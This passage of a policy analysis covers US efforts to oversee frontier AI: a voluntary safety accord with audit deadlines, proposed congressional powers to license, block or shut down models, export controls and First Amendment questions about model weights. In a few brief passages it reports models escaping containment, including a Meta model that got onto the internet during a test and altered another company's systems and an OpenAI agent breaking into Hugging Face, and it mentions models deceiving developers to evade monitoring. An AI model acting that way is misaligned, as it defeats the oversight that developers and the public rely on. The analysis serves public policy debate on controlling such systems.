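According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board committee. The companies also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These promises concern how a company controls its models and do not limit who may buy or download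 them.

The accord contained no dates until December 3, when the companies met the government's AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
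- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Officials would have to punish the company by other means, such as withholding contracts, sending another export letter or asking Congress to pass a law.

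The task force has given mixed signals about whether it would do so. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, describes preventing excessive regulation as part of the task force's purpose. But in October the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It has also commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). That report could lead to reviews that cover more than hacking.

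### Why companies agreed

The terms of outside audits matter to AI companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill that would have required annual audits. Two years later, all three promised the president they would hire auditors, but they largely control the timing and terms.

The direct burden on developers is also small. Rasser argues that a 30-day review could run largely alongside the tests laboratories already do before release. Staged release takes away nothing that ordinary customers already had, whereas the June 12 order cut off people who had built products on Fable 5. Organizations outside the trusted group must wait for protection that others already have, but they have little power to block a private company's decision.

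Companies have several reasons to take part. Government testers may find problems that a company missed, and the company can cite their approval if a competitor later complains. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some companies were proposing safety measures in August to keep receiving federal contracts. Public opinion was another reason to act. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

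Voluntary measures also avoid most of the legal disputes that threatened the bans. If a developer agrees to wait, there is no order for a court to review, and officials do not have to show that answering a query is an export or that a delay is consistent with the First Amendment.

It is harder to say how freely the companies agreed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review "voluntary in name only" because any company that refuses faces the threat of export controls or some other intervention. The events of June support this view. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request within weeks of the Fable shutdown, which had shown what could happen to a company that argued. But the threat cannot explain every restriction, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months before the government used export law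 against it. The threat probably matters most when a company wants to release a model and officials want it to wait.

### The main objections

Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which could repair their products months before smaller competitors. The June order could reinforce this advantage, because a startup cannot see the classified tests and may have no contacts among the officials who help choose trusted partners. Anthropic says it chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that for most of the organizations added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to start with Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but the case for making a qualified small security company wait is weaker once the largest flaws have been fixed.

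Rasser thinks the voluntary approach failed by its own standards, because the administration resorted to a shutdown ten days after choosing it. The lobbying firm BGR was more hopeful when Trump signed the order, before the shutdown. Its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point". The December deadlines make some failures visible, because journalists can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor, but a weak audit would be much harder to detect.

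Another danger is uneven enforcement, because without written penalties officials can treat two companies differently for the same failure. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, while Anthropic was fighting the administration in court months before it signed the accord.

The review's largest gap is that it apparently leaves out open-weight models, after a campaign by Nvidia and a startup association. MacCarthy points to Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, so the review would not cover it.

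Defenders of the exemption say that testing safeguards is pointless if anyone who downloads a model can remove them. But tests also measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and that information is most useful before the weights are public. MacCarthy gives a different reply, that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, through distillation or further training. This is less convincing, because the host of a closed model can watch for both and stop them.

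Moonshot and Z.ai have not signed the accord, and the June order gives them no reason to delay a release for American testing. Officials can download and test their models only after public release, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology has done with one of Z.ai's. MacCarthy proposes requiring models to pass a safety review before they can enter the American market, and using that requirement as leverage in talks with Beijing. The review would have to be mandatory, and it would have the same enforcement problems as a ban on Chinese models.

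## Proposed powers to license, block or suspend models

Only Congress could make such a review clearly mandatory. By early December 2026 its members had made six main proposals for stopping dangerous models or banning the most powerful ones, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft, but none had become law. These proposals would give officials powers written for AI, whereas the June order against Anthropic relied on an export statute that may not cover hosted models.

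### What each proposal would allow

| Proposal | Sponsors | When the government could act | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat); Rep. Jay Obernolte (Republican) co-led the July version | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Before any release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
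| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Before deployment, or at any time in an emergency | Commerce Secretary |
| Senate draft reported in September | Sens. John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Sen. Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Before release of a model judged unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
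| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu (Democrat), Rep. Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | In an imminent or catastrophic emergency | The government; companies must be able to carry out a shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent), Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Whenever a system counts as superintelligent | Congress, through a permanent ban |
| Anthropic's draft | None | When a model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

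*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on disclosure and outside audits. Its duties grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version also includes an emergency power, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination.

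Companies would have to report much smaller problems. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that these count even if no one was harmed. Officials would therefore learn of problems early, but could not suspend a model until they judged a catastrophe imminent. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

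MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would create a full licensing system. Companies would need approval to release an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. But a company can currently decline a review legally, even if it fears the consequences, and MONITOR would remove that option.

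The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Rep. Sara Jacobs says the emergency power would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

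That emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would not apply for 18 months. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the testing rules would start around September 2028. Z.ai reportedly needed only five months to match Claude Mythos Preview, so the first models tested under the act could be several generations newer than those that prompted it.

The Senate draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. No text was public when Reuters described the draft.

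Lieu and Moran unveiled the Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government could also order such measures. The technical requirement would be easy for a company like Anthropic to meet, since it switched off two models in one evening in June.

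Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrote in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, which could include models already on sale.

The July text of FRONTIER defines deployment as making a model available in interstate or foreign commerce, which appears to include posting weights. A power to block release could therefore stop a developer from publishing them. Once the weights are public, a power to suspend would do little, and a kill switch would work only on the copies the developer runs itself.

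### Who would have to go to court

Under the Senate draft, officials would block a model and the company could then sue, whereas Anthropic's draft would require officials to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Anthropic's draft covers only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would test the models, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of one of these kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

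The department would then have to make its own detailed case in court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

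That is a serious flaw, because an order against a popular model will always have visible drawbacks, while the attack it might prevent is uncertain. Critics also objected to letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

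Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a hostile administration. That seems right, but Anthropic's experience also supports the draft's basic point. In June the company lost two products because of a letter that gave no reasons, and the dispute ended before any judge examined the evidence. FRONTIER's written finding would give a judge something to review, and officials could still act before a ruling.

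On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no federal override of stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would override state laws on frontier models and would never let the Commerce Department set safety standards.

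### Remedies short of a shutdown

Rasser argues that an AI security agency should be able to match its response to the problem:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and repairs |
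| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review and involvement of other agencies |

The agency would normally review a model for 30 days before release. If a credible and urgent warning came later, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then issue a temporary order. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and an order would lapse if officials missed their deadlines.

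Suppose that a company hosts a model for 30,000 businesses. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, a researcher tells the agency that a certain prompt makes the model write attack code for the controllers that run water pumps. The agency might proceed as follows:

1. By 9 a.m. on Thursday it has tested the prompt and compared the results with its review from before release. The prompt usually works, and the model finds flaws that the controllers' manufacturer did not know about. Other public models fail at the same task.
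2. The agency treats this as a high-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass. It orders the company to repair the safeguards and, until then, to let only vetted utilities and security firms use the model on industrial controllers. Everyone else can keep using it for other work.
3. The manufacturer receives details of the flaws and starts fixing them.
4. Outside experts check the agency's finding. If the 30 days for a written determination run from Thursday's order, the agency must issue it by April 3 or the order lapses. The company can challenge the result in court.

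If the other models had produced the same code, a fix and monitoring would probably have been enough. Anthropic and David Sacks disagreed about whether the Fable 5 bypass was this mild, and Rasser's agency would have had to decide who was right based on evidence.

The deadlines alone would not have prevented the June shutdown, because its 18 days would have fit within a 30-day temporary order. The requirements for outside validation and a proportionate remedy would have mattered more, but they would depend on the agency classifying bypasses honestly. It could still shut models down by calling every bypass an acute threat.

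To keep industry from capturing the agency, Rasser would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it from the federal budget instead of industry fees, and make Congress renew it periodically. He also argues that the 72-hour limit allows enough time to test one claim about a model the agency already knows. But a foreign or open model that had never gone through the review would be much harder to test.

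In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado proposes starting with the procedure that security researchers use for software flaws. The government would tell the company about the problem in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if the repair failed. Maldonado would also require officials to show that no open-weight or foreign model already offered the same capability, which would prevent restrictions that accomplish nothing. This requirement could cause long arguments, since a foreign model may perform the same task less reliably or be harder for an unskilled attacker to run.

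### Chips, models and remote access

Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have also tried to control foreigners' remote use of technology. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would extend the 2018 export-control act to foreigners who use a controlled item through a network without receiving it. The main concern behind the bill was that Chinese companies could rent American chips they were not allowed to buy.

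The Remote Access Security Act could cover hosted models as well as chips, because it refers to items under US export jurisdiction. BIS would first have to make the model subject to a license. In June the Commerce Department had to argue that answering a question was an export. Under the bill, it could have argued instead that foreign customers were using a controlled item remotely, which describes what Fable 5's customers did much more naturally.

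The BIS rule of November 2026 is narrower and controls only chips. A data center in Malaysia would need a license to rent Moonshot thousands of advanced chips to train its next model, but the rule would not apply if a Moonshot engineer sent questions to Claude. The same document that tightened control over computing also repealed the unused export-control entry for model weights, which was BIS's only general control on models.

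### Control points before and after publication

Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, which would include chips and a company's secret weights. The government can require secure storage and restrict transfers before the weights become public. Maldonado reasons similarly that shutdown powers work fully only on hosted models, so any required evaluation of open models should happen before publication.

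Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open weights let developers everywhere adapt one another's work.

After a model is published, its use can be controlled only through particular services. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* emphasizes cloud services, programming interfaces, identity systems and monitoring tools. For example, a cloud company that hosts an open model could check its business customers and cut off one that was attacking banks. The attacker could move the model to private hardware, but would lose the convenience and perhaps the scale of rented machines.

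dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* suggests a useful principle for dividing these duties, which is to regulate whoever controls each decision. The developer decides whether to publish, the host decides whom to serve, and the user decides what to attempt. The essay would block releases only rarely. This division avoids blaming a developer for everything strangers do with its weights, a fear that helped to unite opponents of California's SB 1047. But it gives the developer's one irreversible decision special importance, and that is where free-speech law creates the most difficulty.

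### Whether weights are speech

*The Open-Weight Paradox* says US courts have consistently treated code as expression protected by the First Amendment, so a restraint on publishing it must pass the most demanding constitutional test. The rulings on the DVD-unlocking program and the gun files show that this overstates the law.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than the source code in the encryption cases, because they mainly control what a machine does. A person who opened the file would see billions of numbers and could not read an argument or a method in them.

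Opponents of restrictions invoke the First Amendment. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on two established rights. The first is Americans' right to receive information from any source and judge it for themselves. The second is companies' right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently confirmed for social media and which Barthold applies to developers' choices about training data, model objectives and guardrails. The Abundance Institute told the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits restrictions on both publishing and using open models.

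Barthold's arguments are strongest when a government restricts a model because it dislikes the model's statements. If officials suspended a chatbot for criticizing the president, a court should readily call that censorship. The arguments are weaker when officials act because a model can break into water systems, since the restriction then concerns the model's actions. Many real cases will be mixed, because people can use the same model file to write attack code and to discuss politics, and a ban on publishing it removes both uses.

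Vagle's proposal to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system is sensible, because Congress does not have the final say on whether model weights are speech. If Congress assumes they are not, the Supreme Court could later disagree and strike down the whole licensing system.

### What a lawful license might require

If weights are speech, requiring a license to publish them is a prior restraint. Courts distrust such restraints because officials can block speech without proving that it would do harm, and the public may never learn what was suppressed. In the Bernstein case, the Ninth Circuit objected that the export licensing rules for encryption software lacked clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review.

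The Supreme Court set out a stricter procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. To block a film, the board now had to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. It could delay the film only briefly before a judge ruled, and the court had to decide promptly. The Court has since relaxed these rules for permits that do not depend on what people want to say, such as those for events in a park. The government would argue that a license based on a model's hacking ability resembles a park permit.

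A cautious legislature would follow the *Freedman* procedure for open weights anyway. After a developer notified the agency that it planned to publish a model, the agency might have 30 days to test the model against written criteria. If the agency found a catastrophic capability, it would have to ask a court to block publication before that deadline. If it did nothing, the developer could publish. The law would also need a short automatic delay while the judge considered the evidence, because nobody could recall the weights after a mistaken release.

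Anthropic's draft comes closest to this procedure, since it makes the government go to court first. Its approach may therefore suit open weights better, though it looks too weak as a general power over hosted models. Congress could let officials suspend a hosted model immediately, subject to quick judicial review, because the company can restore it if the officials turn out to be wrong. The same order against publishing open weights would face a stronger constitutional objection.

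Even a block imposed through careful procedure can fail if similar material is available from another source. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped its case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Likewise, a court might block an American developer from publishing its model's weights and then find that a Chinese company had published a comparable model.

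### Which designs could pass and survive

None of the bills has come close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators described a similar lack of movement in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

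Democrats will then control Congress, but they will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump's signature unless two-thirds of each house votes to override his veto. Thune's and Cruz's support for some power to block models will therefore still matter after Republicans lose the majority. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act will also matter, although one Republican sponsor in the House does not show that many others will follow.

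State laws are the hardest issue to bargain over. Companies want one national rule, and overriding state laws is the main thing Congress could offer them for accepting new duties. But advocacy groups and some conservatives oppose weakening those laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, which should please the advocacy groups but gives companies less reason to support it.

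An emergency power over hosted models has the best chance of attracting a coalition. National security officials would get a faster and legally safer tool than export law. Developers and customers would get written reasons, deadlines and review by a judge, none of which they had in June. The companies that signed the September accord have already promised to hire auditors, so FRONTIER's audits would require little that is new in principle. Nvidia and the cloud companies would lose little business from rare, temporary orders. A clear statute would also remove most of the doubt in court about whether Congress had authorized the government to act.

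MONITOR's licensing system would be harder to pass, because every advanced release would need approval, even if it raised no concerns, and Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing in June. The SAFE AI Act would probably meet stronger resistance from companies, since it combines inspectors, liability and possible limits on the pace of development, but some of their employees may support it. Lieu's office notes that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement in August asking the government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

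A license to publish open weights would probably revive the July campaign by Nvidia and its allies, a campaign MacCarthy thinks went too far. Even mandatory testing provokes suspicion. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Civil-liberties lawyers would probably sue over a license, and a foreign model might replace the blocked American one before the case ended.

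A narrower rule might survive a legal challenge if it required testing before publication and allowed a court to block only a model with a catastrophic capability that nobody else had released. It would seldom block a model, but it could provide a few months to repair software or prepare a defense when an American developer was clearly ahead.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the least chance in Congress. It lacks Republican backing comparable to the Senate draft's, and a permanent ban leaves companies nothing to negotiate over. It might face fewer free-speech objections than a license to publish, because it would restrict building a system more than distributing one, but a court could still object if the definition of "precursor" traits were too vague. The larger problem is that an American ban would not bind foreign developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek, so it could prevent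 superintelligence only with a similar commitment from China and a way to verify that both countries complied.
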